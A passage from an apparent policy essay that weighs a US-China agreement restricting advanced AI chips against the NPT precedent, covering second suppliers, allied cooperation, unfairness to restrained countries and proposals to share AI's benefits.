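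This obstacle could disappear over time if China built a complete chip industry. China would then be the equal partner that the theory describes, and the United States would gain less from its controls. But a second supplier of advanced chips would create another obstacle, because a country refused by one supplier could turn to the other whenever the two rivals quarrelled. Argentina turned to the other superpower in this way in the early 1980s, when it bought heavy water from the Soviet Union.

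An agreement between the United States and China would also be less effective if other countries stopped following their lead. Barnett assumes that each could bring in its allies, but warns that this would become harder if more countries developed advanced AI or became less closely aligned with either power.

Even a workable agreement would be unfair to the countries it restrained. Hunt recounts that in 1968 Alfonso García Robles of Mexico called Latin America's own treaty banning nuclear weapons "far superior to the draft before us", meaning the draft NPT, because the Latin American treaty did not discriminate between its members. Belfield admits that his chip agreement would invite the same complaint. Scher and colleagues defend a council led by the United States and China as a reflection of "underlying geopolitical realities", which explains why those two countries would be in charge but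 doesn't explain why others should accept the arrangement.

Supporters could reply that an AI catastrophe would harm every country, including those that had no part in building it. Many small states supported the NPT for a similar reason, although they resented the privileges it gave the nuclear powers. The reply is much stronger if the leading countries also stop developing AI. If they continued while forbidding others to do so, the restrained countries would still face most of the danger and would also lose the chance to compete.

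The unequal terms would also be more profitable than those of the NPT. The nuclear-weapon states did not sell bombs to the countries that gave them up, but American and Chinese companies would sell AI to the countries that their governments had stopped from making it. One answer is to share the benefits. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which combines limits on chip exports with domestic regulation and broad access to AI's benefits. But Brazil or Indonesia would depend on American and Chinese goodwill for that access, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a foreign customer within minutes.
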